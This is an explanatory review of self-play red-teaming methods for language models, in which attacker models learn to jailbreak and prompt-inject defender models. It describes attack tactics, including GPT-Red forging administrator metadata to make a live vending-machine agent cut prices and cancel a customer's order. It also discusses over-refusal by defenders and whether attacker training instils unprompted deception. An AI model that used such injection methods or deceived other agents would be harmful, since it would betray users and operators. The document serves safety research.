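# Dispositional effects of attacker-defender self-play for red-teaming language models

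## What red-teaming attackers are, and what a lasting disposition would be

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can find and fix its faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) quotes the definition in a 2023 American executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teaming a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly means writing messages that get it to produce something its developer trained it to withhold. At first, people wrote these messages by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), human red-teamers attacked models of three sizes. Among models trained on human feedback, the larger ones were harder to break, while the other kinds of model showed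 no such trend.

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so developers have handed much of the work to other language models. The model that attacks is called the attacker, and the model it attacks is the defender. In newer schemes, the two improve by training against each other, and sometimes one model plays both roles. The attacker is rewarded for making the defender misbehave, which raises a concern about what else it learns from this training.

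### How training shapes a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. Given some text, the procedure computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the resulting mapping from a text to probabilities over replies is called the policy. During training, the model writes a reply, a scorer (often another model) gives it a number called the reward, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

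Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. In symbols, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward, π is the policy in training, π₀ is a reference policy (usually the one it started from), KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the penalty only on texts that come up in training, so it gives weak assurance about behaviour elsewhere. The reward has a similar limit. It scores outputs, and many different internal changes could make the same output more likely. An attacker that writes more effective attacks may have learned a set of tricks, or it may have picked up something more general about how to treat other parties. The score is the same in both cases.

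Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good replies and make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, they supply malicious prompts without example replies and reward the model when it responds safely. Too much of either method makes a model refuse harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones.

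A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fiction. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. The injection is direct when a user's message overrides the instructions of the company that runs the service, and indirect when the text is in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. An indirect injection can harm a user who did nothing wrong, for example when their assistant opens a message and sends private files to a stranger.

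### From fixed targets to self-play

The first attackers were trained against a fixed defender. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. With no special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive answers. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's judgment as the reward. With a weak penalty for departing from its original behavior, the attacker's success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The attacker had found one weakness, and the reward gave it too little incentive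 to find others.

Researchers call this mode collapse, and *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes it as a known problem with earlier prompt generators. One remedy is to reward variety directly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a separate red-teaming model trained to produce attacks that both succeed and differ from one another.

Another remedy is to train the defender along with the attacker. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *MART* that a model's weak points shift as the model changes, so the attacker has to change with it. They started attacker and defender from the same 65-billion-parameter model and trained them in alternating rounds. In each round the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on its earlier successes, and the defender replied. Two reward models scored the replies, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe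 replies became training examples for the attacker, and replies that scored well on both counts became training examples for the defender. The defender began with little safety training, and after four rounds its rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%. Both models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, treated a whole conversation as a game between a red team and a blue team. They optimised both sides and kept a population of different attackers. They aimed for an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy alone. Their results also illustrate the problem with a fixed target, against which 54.7% of an attacker's questions were about stealing and 23.1% about killing.

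Defenders also overfit when developers train them on a fixed list of attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured overfitting in both defenders and attackers. Their defender trained on static attacks soon became nearly perfect against those attacks. But on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way still failed 51.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the same model trained against an attacker that kept adapting. An attacker trained against a fixed defender put 86.3% of its attacks into a single tactic, while one trained against an adapting defender never put more than 29.8% into any one tactic. The effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution (how evenly the attacks spread across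 tactics), was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 against the adapting one.

In self-play, the attacker and defender train against each other and improve at the same time. This does not fully prevent narrowness. Wallace and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an attacker facing a single defender often collapsed onto a few strategies even though the defender was learning too, and they switched to many defenders at once. Fixed targets can still be useful. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that attackers trained against a relatively strong fixed model produced attacks that transferred better to models they had not trained against. Still, the overfitting on both sides is the main reason developers now train capable attackers alongside their defenders.

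### What "the attacker became hostile" can mean

The claim that such training has made a model hostile could be about skill (the model has become good at attacking), willingness (it will attack when asked) or unprompted hostility (it deceives, manipulates or harms when nobody asked). Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Skill is the easiest to test. The tester gives the attacker its role prompt, the instruction that tells it to attack, and runs it against a defender it never trained with. The tester then measures the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the defender fails. This must exclude cases in which the attacker refused to attack, because they would otherwise count as failed attacks.

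A tester can measure willingness by making the same request many times and counting how often the model makes a real attempt, however poor. During self-play, Liu and colleagues' attacker based on Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 1,144 of 4,527 requests, about a quarter, while their attackers based on Qwen 2.5, a Chinese family of models, refused about one in a thousand. A tester who looked only at success rates could have mistaken Llama's refusals for inability. However, the role prompt in these runs introduced the attacker as an assistant to developers, so the figures measure willingness when the job is presented as respectable. A fuller test would vary who makes the request and the reason they give.

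A test for unprompted hostility has to leave out the role prompt. Researchers can instead give the model ordinary work in which it could gain by lying, such as negotiating a delivery date with another company's assistant, and count its lies. The count means little without a comparison, ideally with both the same model before attacker training and a copy trained for equally long that never played the attacker. *Propensity Inference* (2026) repeats a published criticism that earlier studies of unprompted behaviour were anecdotal and lacked clear hypotheses or proper control conditions. To address this, it uses more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, in test environments where 12 factors can be varied independently.

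A model's skill at jailbreaking doesn't always match its willingness to do it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four off-the-shelf reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, with no further help. DeepSeek-R1 got answers with the highest harm grade on 90% of the 70 test requests, but after succeeding it often recognised what had happened, cited ethical or safety constraints and withdrew. Grok 3 Mini did almost as well (87.14%) and kept pressing for more. Qwen3 235B was mostly willing but unskilled. It reached only 12.86%, largely because it kept disclosing its tactics to its target, though it also sometimes mistook its role and began to defend.

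These results don't show whether a model is hostile unprompted, since every attack in the experiment followed from an instruction. A model could break most unfamiliar defenders on request and still be honest about the delivery date, while another could write weak attacks and lie about the date. The second model would look harmless on a red-teaming leaderboard but would be worse to deploy.

### When a tendency counts as a disposition

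A single lie in a single test is not yet a disposition. The word here means a tendency that shows across many situations, including ones unlike the training task. To call it lasting is to add that it stays when the role prompt is gone, and so belongs to the model's default behaviour. The research literature mostly speaks of propensities, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. They give the difference from capability a mathematical form. For a capability, the standard model of test-taking puts the chance of success at

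P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only while θ lies between a lower and an upper limit.

Suspicion of other agents would be one such disposition. A model needs enough of it to resist prompt injections, but not so much that it treats a colleague's routine message as an attack. Attacker training could in principle push a model's suspicion outside this range without changing any of its capability scores.

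Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that existing tests often confuse propensity with capability or refusal. They deliberately use easy tasks, so that a wrong answer reflects a propensity rather than a lack of competence, and they check that a propensity estimated on one set of tasks predicts behaviour on others. Both precautions would suit a test for hostility, although the tendencies they measured, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, are much milder than hostility.

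Capability scores are a poor substitute for measuring propensities directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models made unsafe choices and found the results largely independent of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high on ability, but Gemini had one of the worst propensity scores, while Claude did much better than most of its peers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching. The most worrying known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow harmful task leads to many other kinds of harmful behaviour, and it is the reason to test properly for such tendencies here. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described the science of evaluating propensities and capabilities as nascent.

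### Whose weights learn to attack

How much a bad result would matter depends on whether the attacker shares weights with the deployed model. In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, the attacker and defender are the same model given different instructions. Every update that rewards a successful attack therefore changes the weights that will later be used to answer the public. The developer cannot discard the attacker and keep the defender, so if the attacker role has a lasting effect, it will be present in the model customers use.

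An attacker trained as a separate model can be kept out of deployment. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, and says in *GPT-Red* (2026), its public statement on the project, that it keeps the model apart from those it deploys so that the malicious capabilities do not reach adversaries. The deployed model meets the attacks as text to resist and earns no reward for writing them. A hostile disposition in the attacker would then be mainly a problem of controlling who can run the model and what systems it can access, and of keeping its weights from leaking. That is still a real problem, because a good attacker is worth keeping. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains attacker and defender together, calls its capable attacker a "notable byproduct" with a use in later red teaming.

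The open question for both arrangements is whether a model that is rewarded for making another model fail becomes more inclined to deceive, manipulate or harm when nobody has asked it to attack.

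## Training one model to play both attacker and defender

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender, so the attacker faces an opponent that keeps improving. The researchers used one model partly because a second would have roughly doubled the memory needed for training, and partly to see whether a model could find and repair its own blind spots instead of adapting to the habits of an outside opponent. They trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including a version of Llama that no longer refused harmful requests. A typical run took two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors. Self-play alone took 44 to 48% longer than training a defender on a fixed set of prompts, because the attacker's rewrites added 50% more training examples.

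### One round of the game

Each round starts from a seed prompt, a plainly worded request from the WildJailbreak collection. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign. The benign seeds resemble the harmful ones in form. In one pair, the harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and the benign seed is a request for a program that reads public government files. Half the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest, so the defender receives four kinds of request in equal numbers: plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain benign, and benign but suspicious-looking.

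To play the attacker, the model receives a role prompt and a seed request. It must disguise a harmful seed while preserving its intent, or make a benign seed look dangerous while keeping it benign. It writes out its reasoning and then the new request, with markers separating the two. The same model then plays the defender under its ordinary instructions. It receives only the new request, and it also reasons privately before writing a reply. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other role and from the judge that scores the round.

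Training still affects that reasoning, because when an attack wins, the update makes everything the attacker wrote more likely, including its plan for misleading the defender. The model therefore practices planning deceptions as well as wording them.

### How the judge's labels become rewards

The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. It gives each round three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains an amount r_harm for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount, r_refusal, for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses that amount when it makes the wrong choice. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, so this part of the game is zero-sum: one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. Setting both amounts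 to 1 for illustration gives these scores:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives the harmful help | −1 − 1 = −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 + 1 = +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Answers harmlessly | +1 + 1 = +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Gives a harmful answer | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |

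Jaques, the method's senior author, said in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that the defender loses the game if it refuses a benign prompt. With equal reward sizes the result is strictly a draw, but refusing still leaves the defender 2 points worse off than answering would, and the attacker 2 points better off. The attacker can therefore gain by making the defender too cautious as well as too permissive. As a side effect, these rewards favour a flat refusal over a tactful redirection, because a reply that steers someone away from a harmful request without refusing scores 0 in the table.

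The judge labels the attacker's rewritten version of the request. If the rewrite disguises the harm so well that the judge labels it benign, a harmful answer earns the attacker 0 instead of 2. The attacker therefore earns the most from requests that the judge recognises as harmful but the defender does not. Self-play is unlikely to find weaknesses that the judge and defender share, because exploiting them brings the attacker little reward.

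Two smaller rewards are separate from the zero-sum reward. Both roles earn one for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format. Only the attacker earns the other, for revision faithfulness, which requires the judge's label for the new request to match the kind of seed it came from. Without this reward, an attacker could turn its benign seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would see too few harmless ones. But the check compares only the labels, so an attacker can change the subject entirely and still pass. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed was about.

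### One update for two roles

The algorithm turns each role's total reward R into an advantage, a number for each token that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the token's probability:

A_t = R − β · Σ log(π(y_i) / π₀(y_i)), summed over tokens i from t to the end

π(y_i) and π₀(y_i) are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to token i, and the sum is the usual token-by-token penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01.

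The algorithm then normalises the advantages separately for each role, subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the attacker wins one round in four, with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and +2, and ignore the smaller terms. The average is −1 and the standard deviation about 1.73, so each failed attack gets −0.58 and the successful one gets +1.73, which makes the success count three times as much as each failure. If the algorithm had pooled these rewards with the defender's, the average would have been 0 and the standard deviation 2, so each failure would have got −1 and the success +1.

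If the attacker wins a share p of its rounds, the normalised reward for each win is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1.73 when it wins a quarter of the time and 4.36 when it wins one round in twenty. The attacker therefore gets a clear signal about what works even against a defender that nearly always wins.

Each batch mixes examples from both roles. The algorithm adds up the adjustments from all the examples and changes the shared weights once, limiting how far one step can move any token's probability. Liu and colleagues found that normalising the two roles separately was critical for learning from opposite rewards. This puts the two signals on the same scale, but it doesn't show whether they interfere with each other inside the weights, as critics of the method argue.

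Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mixed in 30,000 supervised examples, half from benign WildJailbreak prompts and half from HelpSteer3, a collection of general assistant tasks. The starting model wrote the replies and then reconstructed reasoning that could have led to them. A filter removed the few harmful replies and mistaken refusals.

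These supervised examples pull the model's everyday behaviour back towards that of the starting model, so they could mask part of any lasting shift in default behaviour caused by playing the attacker. A test for such a shift should compare models trained with and without the examples.

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. A reward r, between −1 and 1, scores each pair of request and reply. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a bare refusal scores 0. The attacker picks a strategy π_A for writing requests, the defender picks a strategy π_D for answering them, and they pull the expected reward in opposite directions:

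min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

where y_A is the request and y_D the reply. Theorem 1 holds that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply to every possible request is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium there is some request to which the defender gives an unsafe reply. An attacker that sent only that request would hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is also −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore improve its score by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

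The argument is valid for a defender that gives one fixed reply to each request. But a language model samples its replies, and the argument then shows only that the average reward on each request is at least 0. If a good safe answer to a request would score above 0, the average can stay positive even if the defender occasionally replies unsafely. A member of the public might send such a request, though an equilibrium attacker never would, since it could do at least as well with another.

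If the attacker sent the request, the defender would gain by always giving the safe answer, so the gap is limited to requests the attacker never sends in equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one. In her talk, Jaques said the game was "at least pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model. The theorem also doesn't cover usefulness, since an unhelpful reply can still count as safe.

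For disposition, the more important omission is that the theorem doesn't constrain the attacker, which it treats as a separate strategy from the defender. In Self-RedTeam, both roles use the same weights with different prompts, and the attacker is supposed to write the most damaging requests it can. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives this as a reason for using separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. That is too strong, because a model could in principle attack under one instruction and refuse under every other. But the safety of such a model depends on who controls its instructions. The reward also scores only the harmfulness of single replies and whether they refuse, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still lie about, for example, a delivery date.

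The rewards Liu and colleagues used in practice include the format and faithfulness terms, which are not zero-sum. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, they propose treating these terms as limits on each player's strategies. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to produce benign requests, and the defender must follow the format and not refuse benign requests. Within those limits the payoff is still zero-sum, and they maintain that the theorem applies unchanged. Nobody can enforce such limits exactly on a neural network, so training uses penalties of strength λ instead. As λ grows without bound, the penalised game approaches the constrained one, and for a large finite λ the error is bounded.

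The defender's replies to its own attacker became almost 100% harmless, which they cite as evidence that their penalties are strong enough. This is weak evidence, because a defender can also reach that rate against an attacker with a limited range of attacks. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with the supervised data still failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which its own attacker had not written.

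### Can the defender win by refusing everything?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that the idealised game has an equilibrium in which the defender refuses every request. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no safe reply scores above 0. Refusing scores 0 and no other reply scores more, so the defender has no reason to change. No request can bring the score of a defender that always refuses below 0, so the attacker has no reason to change either. A defender that gives the best possible safe answer to every request is also in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders score exactly 0, so the reward does not favour the helpful one during training.

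An attacker that occasionally sends other requests changes the defender's expected score only slightly. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if two attackers' distributions over requests differ by δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the defender's expected score differs by at most 2δ. If benign requests are rare, the defender gains little by learning to answer them.

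The objection is right that the theorem is a poor account of what a good model looks like, but it applies less to the training itself, where the rewards differ from those in the theorem. An attacker facing a defender that refuses everything scores −2 on harmful requests and 0 on benign ones, so it would do better to send benign requests. The defender would then gain 2 points a round by answering them. Constant refusal is therefore not an equilibrium under Liu and colleagues' scoring, and the seeds guarantee a steady supply of benign requests anyway.

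Their appendix also rules out constant refusal by forbidding the defender to refuse benign requests. But the theorem's proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, so for the constrained game it needs a different one, such as a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones safely. Such a defender may well exist, but the theorem now has to assume that it does, whereas without the constraint a defender could always refuse everything.

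*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* criticises the zero-sum reward for a different reason, which is that an attacker can gain by making the defender produce gibberish. Under the scores above, a gibberish reply to a harmful request would presumably count as harmless but not as a refusal. The attacker would then get 0 instead of the −2 it gets for a refusal, even though it has extracted nothing harmful.

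### What the attacker learns

Most of the evidence on the attacker concerns the variety of its attacks. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label about 250 attacks from late in self-play training, each with its most prominent tactic from a list of 35 known ones. They did the same for an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. These labels gave the figures reported earlier, 4.6 effective tactics for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the other. The attacker trained alone most often wrapped the request in a detailed story. The gap persisted when the researchers left out the supervised data, so that data doesn't explain it. It was smaller on benign seeds alone, with an entropy of 2.29 for the self-play attacker and 1.71 for the other.

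Five tactics account for 99.2% of the self-play attacks: downplaying the request, placing it in a story, hinting at the harm, giving it a moral justification and using coded language. The attacker is far less repetitive than one trained alone, but it falls far short of covering the entire space of attacks, which Jaques described as the eventual result of this training.

Self-play seems to mainly preserve variety that the model already had. On a measure of how much attacks differ in meaning, the Llama model without refusals scored 0.832 before training and 0.866 after self-play, a gain of 4.1%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 8.62 for the untrained model on its own attacks, 20.00 on attacks from self-play and 24.74 on attacks from self-play with the supervised data. Liu and colleagues take this increase as evidence of new strategies, but the tactic counts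 are better evidence. A model tends to have low perplexity on its own writing, so almost any training would probably cause some increase.

An attacker that shares weights with the defender also seems to produce less varied attacks than one with its own parameters. La Malfa and colleagues trained the two roles as separate adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a fixed base model. At 7 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam attacks averaged 90 tokens, compared with 251 for the separate attacker, and were more alike in wording. Most of them directly reworded the harmful request, while the separate attacker built longer scenarios around it. At 14 billion parameters, the average lengths were much closer (122 and 136 tokens), and the two sets of attacks were about equally varied in meaning at every size. Sharing weights may therefore limit how elaborate the attacks become, at least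 in smaller models, without narrowing what they are about.

### Safety Self-Play

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also have one model play both roles, in a method they call Safety Self-Play. It starts from 5,000 harmful goals. The model writes an attack for a goal and replies to it as defender, and another language model scores the reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful goal). For a score s, the rewards are

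r_att = (s − 1)/4 and r_def = (5 − s)/4

and they always add up to 1. A reply that scores 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. Partial successes count, whereas Self-RedTeam's judge only gives yes-or-no labels. A safe redirection also earns as much as a refusal here.

Training maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards, λ·r_att + r_def, where λ sets the weight of the attacker role. Because the rewards add up to 1, the sum equals λ + (1 − λ)·r_def. If λ is 1, the sum is constant. If λ is below 1, the sum is highest when every attack fails, which a model playing both sides could achieve by writing weak attacks. The two roles stay in competition only if the update credits the attack reward to the attack text and the defence reward to the reply text. Self-RedTeam does this explicitly by computing separate advantages for each role.

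All the training goals are harmful, so no reward discourages needless refusals. A defender that refuses everything gets the maximum reward against any attacker, and the attacker gets 0 whatever it writes. Constant refusal is therefore an equilibrium under the rewards actually used in training, unlike in Self-RedTeam. The trained models did not refuse everything. On OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, the Qwen model refused 25.3% of safe requests, fewer than with any of the four other defences compared. Wang and colleagues report no OR-Bench figure for the undefended model, so it is unclear from this comparison whether self-play made the model more cautious.

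The main addition in Safety Self-Play is a store of past failures. When the attacker's reward falls below 0.5, the method saves the goal, and when the defender's reward falls below 0.5, it saves the attack. Since the two rewards add up to 1, every round fails for exactly one side unless the score is 3. The method chooses which failures to replay by giving each one a priority:

(1 − r̄) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

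where r̄ is the latest reward on that item, n the number of times the method has replayed it, N the number of items in the store and c = √2. The first term favours cases the model handles badly, and the second favours cases it has seldom revisited. In a store of 80 items, about the size at which each role's store levelled off, a complete failure has a priority of 3.96 before its first replay and 2.05 after seven. Once the model earns at least 0.5 on an item, the method removes it.

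Without the store, the two roles' rewards mirrored each other around 0.5, and neither role made lasting progress. With the store, both rewards tended to rise. In any single round, one role's gain is still the other's loss, so both averages can rise only if they cover different rounds, which replay makes possible. Replay also gives the attacker role more practice, because the model returns to the harmful goals on which its attacks failed and keeps trying until one works at least moderately well.

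The resulting attacker is skilled, even against models it did not train against. Wang and colleagues trained one from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it succeeded on 59.0% of test requests against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5, two commercial models from 2024. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with an explicit reward for variety, had similar success rates (57.5% and 32.0%) and produced about equally varied attacks. The comparison doesn't include the same Qwen model before self-play, so we can't tell from it how much of the attacker's skill came from training.

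## Training a separate attacker model

A developer that trains the attacker as a separate model can give it its own tools and computing power. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Most of the training was on prompt injections, with less on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages.

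### How GPT-Red trains

Most of the training tasks are ordinary assistant jobs that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. The defender does the job, and the attacker may alter one part of what the defender reads, usually a tool result (the text returned when a model calls a program such as a search engine) or a few unprotected files. The attacker can't alter files that hold the user's instructions.

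GPT-Red has two tools. One is a command line, where it writes drafts and runs code. The other sends a draft to the defender and reports what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can change a phrase and test again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. In one task it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

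Each iteration of training has seven steps:

1. The algorithm draws a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of starting files and one defender from the population.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker some background, such as the user's last message.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version. The algorithm discards the trial exchanges with the defender.
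4. A mix of programs and language models checks that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The algorithm inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its job from that point.
6. The algorithm scores both sides, checking whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the job.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The rewards in step 6 are usually not zero-sum. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's job, while the attacker earns its reward only by reaching its assigned goal within the rules, so it gains nothing just from spoiling the job. In some image tasks, the attacker must leave the job solvable, for example by keeping the correct figures in a document it replaces. Direct prompt injections are closer to zero-sum, since a program checks whether the defender broke its instructions and often rewards the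 two sides symmetrically.

### Why one defender leads to repetitive attacks

Mode collapse can persist even if the attacker's single defender keeps learning. Once the defender learns to resist one trick, the attacker may just switch to another and repeat that one.

An attacker's best strategy depends on whether it faces one defender or many. Suppose each of nine defenders falls to a different trick. An attacker that always uses the same trick wins one round in nine, while an attacker that first probes its opponent could win nearly every round. Against a single defender, repeating the one trick that works would do as well as probing.

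Wallace and colleagues tested this with an early attacker and nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks that had beaten each defender and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much variety the larger population added, and they judged by qualitative inspection that the finished GPT-Red produces diverse attacks.

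In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a much smaller system, made up of an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that scores the defender's replies. They also reward the attacker for beating models from other families. When trained without those extra targets, the attacker was weaker against all three models they tested it on.

They also compared attackers trained with and without two other features: updates to the defender and evaluator between rounds of attacker training, and a penalty for attacks that resemble earlier successes. These are the results after four rounds:

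| Training | Variety score | Success against Nemotron Nano | Success against Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Updates only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

(The paper's text gives 2.8% instead of 0.2% for the last figure.) The most repetitive attacker did best against the weaker model and worst against the stronger one. Training the other models affected variety far more than penalising repetition did.

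### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of a 2025 competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections against AI agents. The scenarios differed from those in training, and the defender was GPT-5.1. In a post accompanying Wallace and colleagues' paper, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

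Some of this gap comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and did much better once it could test its drafts. With the same access, GPT-Red did better still and succeeded more often for a given number of queries. Since GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, this last difference is the best evidence that attacker training added skill. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

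The two models also attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked a live agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live agent by inventing metadata that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI had assigned the goals, so the result is evidence of skill and of willingness to attack when asked, but not of unprompted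 hostility.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a production model that OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On deliberately difficult sets of indirect injections that OpenAI had kept out of training, its success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors may account for some of the failures. According to the paper, OpenAI has used earlier versions of the attacker to train production models since GPT-5.2, but the post gives GPT-5.3 as the first.

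### Three smaller designs

Three published methods use separate attackers with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters: TriPlay-RL, Meta's AdvGame (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*), and the method in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026). The methods differ from GPT-Red, and from one another, in how they train and reward each model.

| Method | Models trained | What earns the attacker its reward | What earns the defender its reward | What is left |
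|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | An attacker and many defenders, together | Reaching the assigned goal with a valid attack | Resisting the attack and finishing the job | An attacker for internal use, and the defenders |
| AdvGame | An attacker and a defender, together | Compliance with harmful requests, evasion of benign ones | Evasion of harmful requests, compliance with benign ones | Both models |
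| TriPlay-RL | An attacker, a defender and an evaluator, in turn | Unsafe replies from several models, with the original meaning kept and little repetition | +1 for safe help, 0 for a refusal, −1 for an unsafe reply | All three models |
| MAGIC | An attacker and a defender, in turn | The defender's loss, plus a term for correct format | Harmless replies, and refusing only harmful requests | Both models |

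AdvGame's judge does not score replies one at a time. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version by the defender's standard, then compares those two answers by the attacker's standard to decide which version wins. A version that changes the meaning of the seed loses to one that keeps it. The attacker then minimises

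−log σ(β · [log(ρ(x_w)/ρ₀(x_w)) − log(ρ(x_l)/ρ₀(x_l))])

where x_w is the winning version, x_l the losing one, ρ and ρ₀ the probabilities that the current and starting attackers give to a text, σ the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, and β = 0.1. At the start the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The defender learns from its pairs of answers in the same way.

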